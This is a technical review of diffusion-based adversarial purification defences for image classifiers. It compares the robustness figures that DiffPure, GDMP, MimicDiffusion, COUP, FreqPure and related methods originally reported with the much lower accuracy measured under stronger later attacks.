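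GDMP's other published results don't isolate the effect of the guidance. On CIFAR-10, GDMP kept 79.57% accuracy under BPDA+EOT, but there is no unguided figure for comparison. Its main ImageNet result, 70.94% at 4/255, was measured against another preprocessor-blind attack. Under BPDA at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, accuracy fell only from 73.71% to 68.8%, which suggests that the attack was weak.

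Guidance prevented the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy that otherwise occurred as the number of diffusion steps grew. So guidance preserves the image's content, but it is unclear whether guidance preserves the adversarial perturbation equally well.

In the one-value Gaussian example it does. Unguided purification keeps a fraction $f = \sigma_0^2/(\sigma_0^2+v)$ of a perturbation, with $v = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Exact squared-error guidance acts like a second noisy copy of the attacked image, with some variance $v_g$, and replaces $v$ by $v'$:

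$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \frac{1}{v_g}$$

If a colour value has a standard deviation of 0.5 across clean images, noising it to $t^* = 0.3$ and denoising it without guidance leaves 14% of the perturbation. Adding guidance with $v_g = 0.126$ raises this to 68%, the same share that unguided purification leaves at $t^* = 0.1$. Guidance also increases the image's own deviation from the average by the same factor. In this example, noising more and adding guidance therefore retains the same shares of content and perturbation as noising less, so a guide has to treat the two differently to do better.

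### Starting from pure noise

Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, start the reverse process from pure Gaussian noise instead of the noised input. They use squared-error guidance, at nearly the same scale as GDMP, to supply the image's content. They argue that an attacked image still carries corrupted structure after noise is added, and that this structure can trap the reverse process in regions where the classifier is easy to fool.

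On CIFAR-10, the method had 91.40% accuracy on clean images and 89.62% under preprocessor-blind PGD at 8/255. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 91.89% when starting from noise with guidance, 83.68% when starting from the attacked image with guidance, and 79.54% when starting from the attacked image without guidance. The attack in this comparison had an $\ell_2$ limit of 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5, so the differences probably reflect how well each version preserved the image more than how well it removed the attack.

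Wu and colleagues also varied the randomness of the reverse process. Accuracy was 91.41% with full randomness, 86.34% with a fifth of the usual noise and 10.03%, about the same as guessing, with none. They conclude that less randomness leaves the model more fragile under PGD. A simpler explanation is that their algorithm multiplies the guidance by the variance of the reverse noise, so removing the noise also removes the guidance. The purifier then generates an image unrelated to the input, and the classifier can only guess the input's label.

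Starting from noise keeps the perturbation out of the starting point, but the guide must then supply everything the classifier needs, and it can also carry the perturbation. Wu and colleagues left stronger adaptive attacks to future work and certified only an unguided purifier. The smoothing theorem requires that everything after the forward noise depend on the input only through one noisy copy, but guidance uses the attacked image again at every step.

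### A distance that ignores small differences

Song and Lai (2023), in *MimicDiffusion*, also start from pure noise, but try to make the guide insensitive to the perturbation. Let $\hat x$ be the current estimate of the clean image $x$, and $\delta$ the perturbation. The gradient of the squared distance to the attacked image is $2(\hat x - x - \delta)$, which contains $\delta$. The Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead, and its gradient is only a sign for each colour value:

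$$\nabla_{\hat x}\,\|\hat x - x - \delta\|_1 = \mathrm{sign}(\hat x - x - \delta)$$

If $\hat x$ differs from the clean value by more than the attacker's limit, subtracting $\delta$ cannot change the sign of the difference. The attacked image then gives the same guidance as the clean one would.

Suppose an attack has raised a colour value from 0.412 to 0.475. If the estimate is 0.6, both the clean and attacked images would pull it down. If it is 0.44, the clean image would pull it down, but the attacked image pulls it up. The protection therefore fails once the estimate is close enough to fall between the two values, and the guidance distance is still smallest at the attacked image.

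To remedy this, MimicDiffusion applies guidance only between 50% and 20% of the way up the noise schedule, leaving the last steps unguided, and adds a term that compares the two images after enlarging them fourfold by bicubic interpolation. This interpolation is linear, because it computes each new pixel as a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so it treats the perturbation like any other difference. Song and Lai describe it as a non-linear operation that pushes the images further apart than the perturbation's size, but the total distance grows mainly because there are more pixels to add up.

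On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the reported accuracy was 93.32% on clean images, 92.67% under AutoAttack and 92.00% under BPDA+EOT. Replacing squared distance with Manhattan distance raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.07% to 89.10%, and restricting guidance to the middle steps raised it to 92.60%.

An attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point is suspicious, especially here, because the input affects the purifier only through signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates exactly may find no gradient to follow, even if damaging perturbations exist. BPDA avoids this derivative, but it badly overstated ADP's robustness. An attacker who knows the design could compute gradients using a smooth approximation of the sign function. Testing both distances this way would show how much of the 32-point gain is real.

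### Guidance from the classifier's confidence

A guide can also steer by class. COUP, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, replaces the score with

$$s_\theta(x,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_x \log \max_y \hat p(y\mid x)$$

where $\hat p(y\mid x)$ is the base classifier's probability for class $y$. The extra term moves the image away from decision boundaries. COUP omits forward noising and feeds the attacked image directly into the reverse process at $t^* = 0.1$. The best weight was $\lambda = 1$. If all classes are equally common, the sum is then the score of images belonging to whichever class the classifier currently favours.

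The guide is meant for places where classes overlap. The most probable images there may lie on a decision boundary, and unguided denoising can carry an image across it. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with two overlapping bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5. They started 100,000 runs at 0.2 and counted those that ended below zero. Guidance reduced these errors when the classifier was accurate, but did not do so reliably when they added a lot of noise to it. Their supporting proof assumes a correct classifier and an image that starts on the right side of the boundary.

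An attack is designed to violate both assumptions. With two classes, the strength of the guidance is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the more probable class. This factor is 0.4 at 60% confidence and 0.01 at 99%, so guidance is strongest when the two probabilities are close, and it always favours the more probable class. If the perturbation has made the wrong class more probable, guidance reinforces the error. Zhang and colleagues examined 14 images on which unguided purification had failed, and found that guidance quickly raised confidence in the true class. However, they had computed those attacks on the unguided purifier, so the perturbations were not optimised to mislead the guidance.

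COUP's advantage over DiffPure depends on the attack. Each cell gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, first at 8/255 and then at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

| Test | DiffPure | COUP |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues | 70.64 / 78.58 | 73.05 / 83.13 |
| PGD+EOT, Liu and colleagues | 55.96 / 75.78 | 50.78 / 71.19 |

COUP scores higher than DiffPure in its developers' tests on 512 images, but lower under PGD+EOT. This comparison doesn't show whether guidance causes the lower score, because COUP also lacks DiffPure's forward noise. A possible remedy is to take the guidance from a classifier trained to resist attacks, as *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) does.

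### Contrastive guidance

*Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines the gradient of a contrastive loss with the diffusion network's output at each step. This guidance uses neither a label nor a direct comparison with the input. The loss is lower when an image is similar to its positive pair and different from its negative pairs. The positive pair can be the same image one reverse step earlier, and the negatives can be other images in the batch. The guidance should make the images in a batch easier to tell apart.

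Their theory uses two classes of points, $x = y\mu + \xi$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $\mu$ is the class signal and $\xi$ is random noise. Guidance from a positive pair contributes the term

$$2\,\langle x,\mu\rangle\,\mu$$

which moves the point further along the signal in whichever direction it already leans. This helps as long as the point still leans the right way. In the attack they analyse, it does. The perturbation is a combination of the training points' noise vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, and it works because the classifier has absorbed some of that noise. An attacker who pushed along $\mu$ far enough to reverse the lean would get help from the same term. The analysis also assumes that negative pairs come from the opposite class, which unlabelled batches cannot ensure. And if the negatives do come from the batch, someone who controls several of its images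 might influence how the purifier treats the others.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, list contrastive guidance at 77.08% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 63.60% for DiffPure. Contrastive guidance falls to 49.22% under PGD+EOT, even though that attack ran for only half the usual number of steps. It is unclear whether this beats DiffPure under PGD+EOT, because Pei and colleagues list DiffPure at 56.84%, while Nguyen and colleagues collected results that list it at 46.84%.

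### Keeping the low frequencies

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images across several classifiers, attacks and perturbation limits, and found that attacks disturbed both amplitude and phase more at higher frequencies. Their method, FreqPure, therefore takes low frequencies from the input and leaves the rest to the diffusion model. At every reverse step it does the following:

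1. Estimate the clean image from the noisy one and take its Fourier transform.
2. Replace its low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
3. Move its low-frequency phases to within a fixed range of the attacked image's phases.
4. Transform back and use the result to compute the next, less noisy image.

Attacks affect phase at every frequency, so FreqPure does not copy the phases outright, as a copy would preserve the perturbation. *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps FreqPure's procedure and also adapts the forward noise to the magnitudes of an image's frequencies.

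Unlike a plain distance, this guide treats content and perturbation differently, provided they occupy different frequencies. Pei and colleagues' analysis shows that forward noise changes amplitudes by a similar amount at every frequency. Natural images have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies, so the noise disturbs those proportionally less. Unguided purification therefore already preserves low frequencies better, although Pei and colleagues argue that it damages all frequencies indiscriminately. FreqPure strengthens this bias toward low frequencies.

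On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FreqPure's accuracy was 92.19% on clean images, 77.35% under AutoAttack and 59.39% under PGD+EOT. Pei and colleagues tested its components under AutoAttack, the weaker of the two attacks.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 91.79 | 71.68 |
| Amplitude only | 89.07 | 77.35 |
| Phase only | 91.41 | 76.17 |
| Both | 92.19 | 77.35 |

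Copying amplitudes alone reduced clean accuracy, which is odd because that step is meant to preserve content. Adding the phase step recovered three points of clean accuracy but left robust accuracy unchanged. The attacks used gradients from a shortened version of the purifier, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients are difficult to compute.

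The frequency pattern comes from attacks that had no reason to avoid high frequencies. An attacker who knows FreqPure has a reason to, because it copies the input's low-frequency amplitudes unchanged into every estimate. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes suitable attacks, which optimise changes to an image's amplitudes or phases directly. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, also includes a low-frequency attack, which limits perceptual difference instead of the change to each pixel. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy on 64 CIFAR-10 images to 0.0% for both a one-step denoiser and DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. Neither purifier used guidance, and the looser limit rules out a direct comparison with the 8/255 results. But the perturbations survived purifiers that replace much of the input, and FreqPure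 copies part of the same frequency range directly into its output.

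## What the reported robustness numbers measured

Purifiers generally scored below adversarially trained classifiers until 2022, when Nie and colleagues reported that their purifier, DiffPure, beat the leading adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other groups then attacked DiffPure within the same perturbation limits and measured much lower accuracy, so the differences come from the attacks and from how each group counted a success.

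### DiffPure's headline results

The table compares DiffPure under AutoAttack with the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture in Nie and colleagues' comparison, excluding classifiers trained on extra images. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

| Test | Base classifier | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
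|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 / 70.64 | 87.50 / 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07 / 71.29 | 88.74 / 66.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 / 78.58 | 91.79 / 78.32 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79 / 40.93 | 64.02 / 37.89 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 73.63 / 43.18 | 66.50 / 35.50 |

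DiffPure was about five points more accurate than adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Against $\ell_2$ attacks the two were level, differing by 0.26 points, or about one image in the test sample. Extra training images raised the larger adversarially trained networks to 68.56% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 81.44% against $\ell_2$ attacks. The $\ell_2$ figure is slightly above DiffPure's 80.60% with the same architecture.

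Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 images, because attacking DiffPure takes a lot of computation. They re-tested most of the rival classifiers on the same sample. Ten of the eleven CIFAR-10 rivals in the $\ell_\infty$ comparison scored higher on it than on the full test set, and the average difference across all eleven was 1.2 points. The sample therefore seems slightly easy, and DiffPure's robust accuracy would probably be a little lower on the full test set, but this doesn't give DiffPure an advantage over its rivals.

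Nie and colleagues ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised defences, and reported the lower accuracy. They averaged each gradient over 20 runs, after finding that accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack stopped falling at about five. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If every run's gradient is wrong in the same way, accuracy will stop falling even though the attack is still weak.

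### One purifier, four attacks

Nie and colleagues also reported a robust accuracy of 81.40% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used the same classifier and $t^*$ as for the 70.64% result, and only the attack differed. Their paper contains four such figures for this system.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | Nothing about the purifier | 89.58 |
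| Square | The system's outputs | 85.42 |
| BPDA+EOT | The identity function in place of the purifier's gradient | 81.40 |
| AutoAttack | Gradients through the purifier, by the adjoint method | 70.64 |

The paper reports 81.40% robust accuracy under one attack and 70.64% under another, so quoting the higher figure without naming the attack would overstate the robustness already known by more than ten points. Even the 70.64% is only an upper bound, and later tests found lower accuracy.

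BPDA assumes that a small change to a purifier's input causes the same change in its output. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve clean images, so the assumption works fairly well for those methods. Diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images, so the assumption fails for them. A purifier can therefore score well under BPDA simply because it changes images more.

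For the same reason, BPDA can rank defences in the wrong order. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) measured robust accuracy under BPDA of 75.59% for the guided purifier GDMP and 66.91% for ADP. When they attacked with gradients through the purifiers, GDMP fell to 24.06% and ADP to 33.48%.

Nie and colleagues included Square as a check for gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker. Square did less damage than AutoAttack, and they took this as direct evidence against masking. But while the check can reveal masking if Square does more damage, it can't rule masking out, because a black-box attack may do less damage just because it is weak. The check did not reveal an overestimate of robustness that later proved to be more than 20 points.

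### What the adjoint method does

To find out how changing the input would change the classifier's answer, the attacker has to trace the effect back through about 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory for this, so the adjoint method stores only the final image. It solves the denoising equation in the opposite direction, with the same random noise, to regenerate the intermediate images as it needs them. Alongside, it solves a companion equation for the gradient $a(t) = \partial L/\partial x(t)$:

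$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a, \qquad f(x,t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]$$

The calculation starts from the gradient at the purified image and works back to the noisy image at $t^*$. From there, the closed-form formula for forward noising gives the gradient with respect to the original input. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

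The backward solution would retrace the forward one exactly only if the steps were infinitely small. Suppose each denoising step shrinks some feature of the image by 5%. A simple solver running in the opposite direction enlarges it by 5%, which restores only $0.95 \times 1.05 = 99.75\%$ of the earlier value. After 100 steps, the regenerated feature has only 78% of its true size. Using 1,000 steps, each a tenth as long, would reduce this error from 22% to 2.5%. Because of the error, the attacker computes the network's derivatives at images that the purifier never produced, and the gradient may point in a poor direction.

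Nie and colleagues checked their gradients on the one-value Gaussian example, where the exact answer is known, and found that the error shrank steadily with the step size. This check cannot detect the problem just described, because a Gaussian's score is a straight line. Its derivative is the same everywhere, so regenerating the wrong intermediate value doesn't change the gradient. A neural network's derivatives depend on the image, so the same mistake can make the gradient wrong.

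Lee and Kim ran the same PGD+EOT attack on DiffPure with two kinds of gradient. With adjoint gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38%. With gradients backpropagated directly through a surrogate, a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, it was 46.84%. The surrogate gradients made the attack much stronger, even though the surrogate is an approximation and the adjoint method is exact in theory.

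Step size may not be the whole explanation, because Nie and colleagues had found that much smaller steps barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. But Lee and Kim found a similar fault in SODEF, a defence that passes data through a differential equation designed to settle at stable points. The underlying classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF added, robust accuracy was 57.76% under attacks using adjoint gradients but 49.28% under attacks using direct gradients, so the added component had made the classifier easier to attack.

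### The re-tests of 2023 and 2024

Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. Under AutoAttack, the weaker test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was still 63.60% even with the better gradients. So its drop from 70.64% to 46.84% reflects both better gradients and a different attack.

One evaluation of GDMP contradicts the claim that guidance improves robustness. Robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with squared-error guidance and 6.88% with structural-similarity guidance, while clean accuracy rose from 87.70% to 93.75%. This would be expected if the guide copies the perturbation along with the content. Liu and colleagues later measured a higher 40.97% for the squared-error version, but they used a shorter attack that averaged fewer runs.

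In *DiffAttack*, Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li developed a different attack, which adds a loss at intermediate stages of denoising. This loss rewards the attacker for driving the denoised image away from the noised image at the same noise level, so the attacker does not depend entirely on gradients passed back through the whole purification process. The attack also uses checkpointing to save memory. On CIFAR-10, it lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and from 78.58% to 64.06% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

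Other groups did not always find DiffAttack so effective, so the close agreement between 46.84% and 46.88% is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with the larger WideResNet-70-16 to 45.31%. In tests published with a later attack, DiffHammer, the same combination averaged 57.60% accuracy against DiffAttack over ten purifications of each image. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the estimates range from DiffAttack's 64.06% to the 79.45% that Lee and Kim measured with PGD+EOT, which is no lower than DiffPure's original figure.

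Li and colleagues' results independently support a figure in the mid-forties. They attacked DiffPure as a baseline for their own purifier, ADBM, using full gradients and averaging many runs, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy and 90.49% clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured a higher robust accuracy, 55.96%, but their attack took only 20 steps and averaged ten runs.

### Counting success against a random defence

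All these tests leave open what should count as a successful attack when the same image can be labelled correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. In their 2024 conference paper *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues considered an attacker who is trying to log in to a system, can submit the same image several times, and needs only one error to succeed. They therefore purified each image ten times and reported both the average accuracy and the share of images labelled correctly all ten times.

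DiffHammer also changes how gradients are averaged. A perturbation may work on some random purifications but not on others, so averaging over all of them can mix conflicting directions. DiffHammer estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. The table shows its results against DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier.

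| Attack | Average accuracy (%) | Correct all ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 |
| PGD, averaged gradients | 52.73 | 31.05 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 |

The 22.66% is a fair estimate for a system that allows ten tries, but it is not comparable to DiffPure's original 71.29%, which used a less strict count. The stricter count lowers accuracy by 14 points even without an attack, because random purification sometimes causes the classifier to get a clean image wrong.

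The two columns also show that attacked images differ greatly in how often they are labelled correctly. More than one in five were labelled correctly in all ten runs, whereas only about one in 5,000 would have been if every image had the same 42.54% chance on each run. For about 46% of images, the outcome varied from run to run, and for those a single test is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

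Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went back to the gradients. They found that earlier programs for computing exact gradients contained errors. Some evaluated the denoising network at slightly different times in the forward and backward calculations, because of rounding. Others left out the gradient that passes through guidance, and most averaged too few runs. With these faults corrected, ten attack steps were enough to reduce DiffPure to 48.05% when each attacked image was purified once. A longer run of AutoAttack on 256 images left 17.19% correct on all ten purifications. Plain PGD in the DiffHammer tests had left 31.05%. (The comparison table in *DiffBreak* gives 36.91% for this, which is GDMP's figure, and has the two entries the wrong way round.)

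They also disagree with Wang, Fu and colleagues about why the earlier attacks failed. Once the gradients were correct, DiffHammer's selective weighting gave no clear advantage. When the system decided by majority vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under standard AutoAttack, a difference of three images. DiffHammer did worse than AutoAttack against GDMP, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.80%. DiffHammer's ten-point lead over PGD in its developers' tests may therefore have come partly from compensating for poor gradients.

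Kassis and colleagues support their results with a theorem, which they interpret as showing that an attack through the purifier makes the diffusion model itself produce adversarial images. They describe the attack as changing the model's weights, but the weights stay fixed, and the notation only means that the network's output depends on its input. The proof shows that the attack's gradient is an average over all the random paths an image could take. The measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem, which explains why an attacker can influence the purifier but doesn't establish how much accuracy a perturbation of limited size can destroy.

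The correction by Kassis and colleagues matters most for purifiers that receive the input only through guidance. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise, had a reported accuracy of 92.67% under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured an accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications. Only 2.73% of images were classified correctly every time.

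### What defenders can reply

A defender can counter resubmission by taking a majority vote over several purifications, as Kassis and colleagues recommend. Suppose an attacked image fools a single purification 30% of the time. Ten submissions then have a 97% chance of at least one success. If the system instead purifies each submission ten times and the wrong label needs at least six votes, one submission succeeds about 5% of the time. Ten submissions still have a 38% chance of at least one success, so a system that allows many attempts needs more votes per submission.

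Voting does little when an attack succeeds on most runs, since the majority is then wrong. With voting, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45%, compared with 17.19% when all ten runs had to be correct, but this is no higher than the single-run results. Lee and Kim similarly found that combining several runs raised clean accuracy, by 8 points in one setting, but left robust accuracy about the same. Each extra run also adds to the defender's computation.

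The computation an attack requires could also serve as a defence, but newer methods have reduced it. Lee and Kim's attack ran 20 purifications in each of 200 steps, or 4,000 per image. DiffHammer achieved 90% of the best attack's effect with about 200 purifications, in about 20 steps of ten, and computed a full gradient through only one purification per step. Kassis and colleagues ran purifications in parallel and stopped at the first success, which made their attack up to 41 times faster.

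An attack is harder when the attacker can see only the outputs. In Kang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy against each of two output-only attacks, Square and SPSA. Keeping the purifier secret may therefore offer some practical protection. But DiffPure uses public networks, and perturbations that Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed on a different diffusion purifier also worked against it.

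Researchers have also responded with new purifiers. Lee and Kim's eight-pass schedule reached 55.82% under PGD+EOT, and several later designs have reported almost 60%. *TARO*, from May 2026, reports that its purifier withstands DiffBreak's low-frequency attack much better than a DiffPure variant does. That attack reduced the original DiffPure to about 3% on CIFAR-10 under majority voting, but it has no fixed limit on the change to each colour value, so the result belongs with the evidence on other attack types. The main results in *DiffBreak* do not include these newer purifiers, so they do not establish whether the reported figures would hold under the corrected gradients or fall as far as MimicDiffusion's did.

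### DiffPure beside adversarial training

RobustBench excludes randomised defences such as DiffPure, so any comparison between DiffPure and the models it ranks has to combine results from different attacks. In 2022, RobustBench listed a robust accuracy of 63.44% at 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra images. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Nie and colleagues took from the list, the highest robust accuracy was 66.58%, for a larger network trained with extra images. These classifiers are deterministic and easy to differentiate, so AutoAttack tests them well.

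DiffPure thus went from leading by about five points with WideResNet-28-10 to trailing by about 17. The current leader is at least as far ahead, unless stronger attacks have since lowered the old scores, because new entries can only raise the top of a ranking. The purifiers with reported scores of almost 60% also remain below the 2022 entries. LoRID reported 66.40% with a larger classifier, but it used AutoAttack, which has proved the weaker test for random purifiers.

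The gap was also wide on SVHN, where Lee and Kim measured 34.30% for DiffPure and listed 60.90% for adversarial training. The results were closer on ImageNet. Under PGD at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, DiffPure had 38.71% robust accuracy, the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison had 39.11%, and the eight-pass purifier had 42.15%. Those attacks used only 20 steps, and DiffPure's lower accuracy of 28.13% under DiffAttack suggests that they missed some of its weaknesses.

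The table lists the original and later figures for each defence. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise. "Vote" means that a majority of several purifications decides the label, and the other later figures do not use voting.

| Method | Original accuracy (%) | Original attack | Later accuracy (%) | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 70.01 | BPDA+EOT | 33.48 | PGD+EOT, direct gradients |
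| GDMP | 75.59 | BPDA, measured by Lee and Kim | 24.06 | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 46.84 | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 42.54 | DiffHammer, average of ten runs |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16, vote | None reported | None | 39.45 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients |
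| DiffPure, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 | 78.58 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 64.06 | DiffAttack |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, 4/255, ResNet-50 | 40.93 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 28.13 | DiffAttack |
| MimicDiffusion, vote in later test | 92.67 | AutoAttack, guidance gradients missing | 25.78 | AutoAttack, corrected gradients |

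## The claim of robustness to unseen attack types

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust to the perturbations used in training but can leave it vulnerable to others. Nie and colleagues argue that purification avoids this problem because training a purifier only on clean images requires no assumptions about the attack, so the purifier should also work against unforeseen attacks. The low scores in later tests don't establish whether this claim is true, because a defence can be moderately robust to many types of attack without being highly robust to any.

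The argument rules out one reason a purifier might fail against a new attack, but the purifier still has to remove the perturbation. Any part of the perturbation that it leaves reaches a base classifier with almost no robustness of its own.

### Unseen in training, but not in tuning

An attack is unseen if the purifier never trained on it, and also unforeseen if the defender did not have it in mind when choosing the noise level, step sizes or guidance. DiffPure's networks trained on no attacks, but Nie and colleagues compared noise levels by running attacks, and the best $t^*$ depended on the attack. GDMP, LoRID and NADD also use settings that depend on the expected attack.

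*TARO* gives a clear example of what happens when the settings suit one attack and the attacker uses another. This purifier denoises the image from a low noise level, which gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, and from a higher one, which gives a smoother estimate $u_c$. It then moves the image towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and repeats. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD+EOT was highest at $\gamma = 1.5$, at 87.04%. With the same setting, accuracy was only 69.33% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 improved the $\ell_2$ result by about four points but cost seven points against the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

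A penalty on disagreement between the two estimates raised $\ell_2$ accuracy at $\gamma = 1.5$ to 89.05% and left $\ell_\infty$ accuracy about the same. One setting now worked against both attacks, but only after the developers had tested against both. They acknowledge that these settings need careful selection for each threat model. The percentages may be too high, because the attack approximated the purifier's gradient with a single step. Against AutoAttack applied through the whole purification process, a version without the penalty had 71.09% accuracy on 128 images.

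### One DiffPure setting against three attacks

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a single setting, $t^* = 0.125$, and a ResNet-50 classifier. The attacks were AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, and StAdv, which bends the image.

They took the attack limits and several of the rival results from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, who had developed a form of adversarial training for unforeseen attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) limits how different the attacked image looks instead of how much each colour value changes. It estimates this difference with the LPIPS distance,

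$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

where $\phi(x)$ collects a neural network's normalised internal activations for image $x$. PAT-self uses the network it is training to measure the distance, and PAT-AlexNet uses a separate one. The table combines both groups' results, with all accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
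| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Adversarial training, StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 | Not reported |

Training against one type of attack often gives little protection against another. The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks has 49.0% accuracy under those attacks but 4.8% under StAdv, and the one trained on StAdv has almost no accuracy under the other two main attacks. DiffPure has at least 55% accuracy under all three.

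Nie and colleagues report leads of 30, 36 and 5.4 points over earlier defences designed for unseen attacks. The smallest lead, on StAdv, depends on which defences they included in the comparison. They list PAT-self but not PAT-AlexNet, which did better than DiffPure on StAdv but had about 17 points lower clean accuracy.

DiffPure's results also come from attacks that later work found too weak. In a similar test, a stronger attack lowered its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by about 24 points. A drop of that size would bring the 70.0% here to about 46%, slightly below the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But DiffPure would have to lose more than 50 points to fall behind that network on $\ell_2$ or StAdv. It therefore probably does resist a wider range of attacks than a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, but its advantage over PAT is less certain.

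An attacker can also try several types of attack and needs only one to work. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore report union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack tested. Union accuracy across the four types in the table was 1.0% for $\ell_\infty$ training and 27.8% for PAT-AlexNet. Training on the strongest of several attack types at each step gave 21.4%. Nie and colleagues give no union accuracy for DiffPure. Based on its three separate results, it could be anywhere from 0% to 55%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images.

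### The Langevin purifier against ℓ2 attacks

Hill and colleagues had made a similar comparison with their Langevin purifier. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a range of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, and compared the purifier with two classifiers trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, one by standard adversarial training and one by a semi-supervised method. The purifier was less robust than the semi-supervised classifier to $\ell_\infty$ attacks but more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. It also did much better than the standard adversarially trained classifier at medium and large $\ell_2$ limits. They suggest that this is partly because their method uses no attacks in training.

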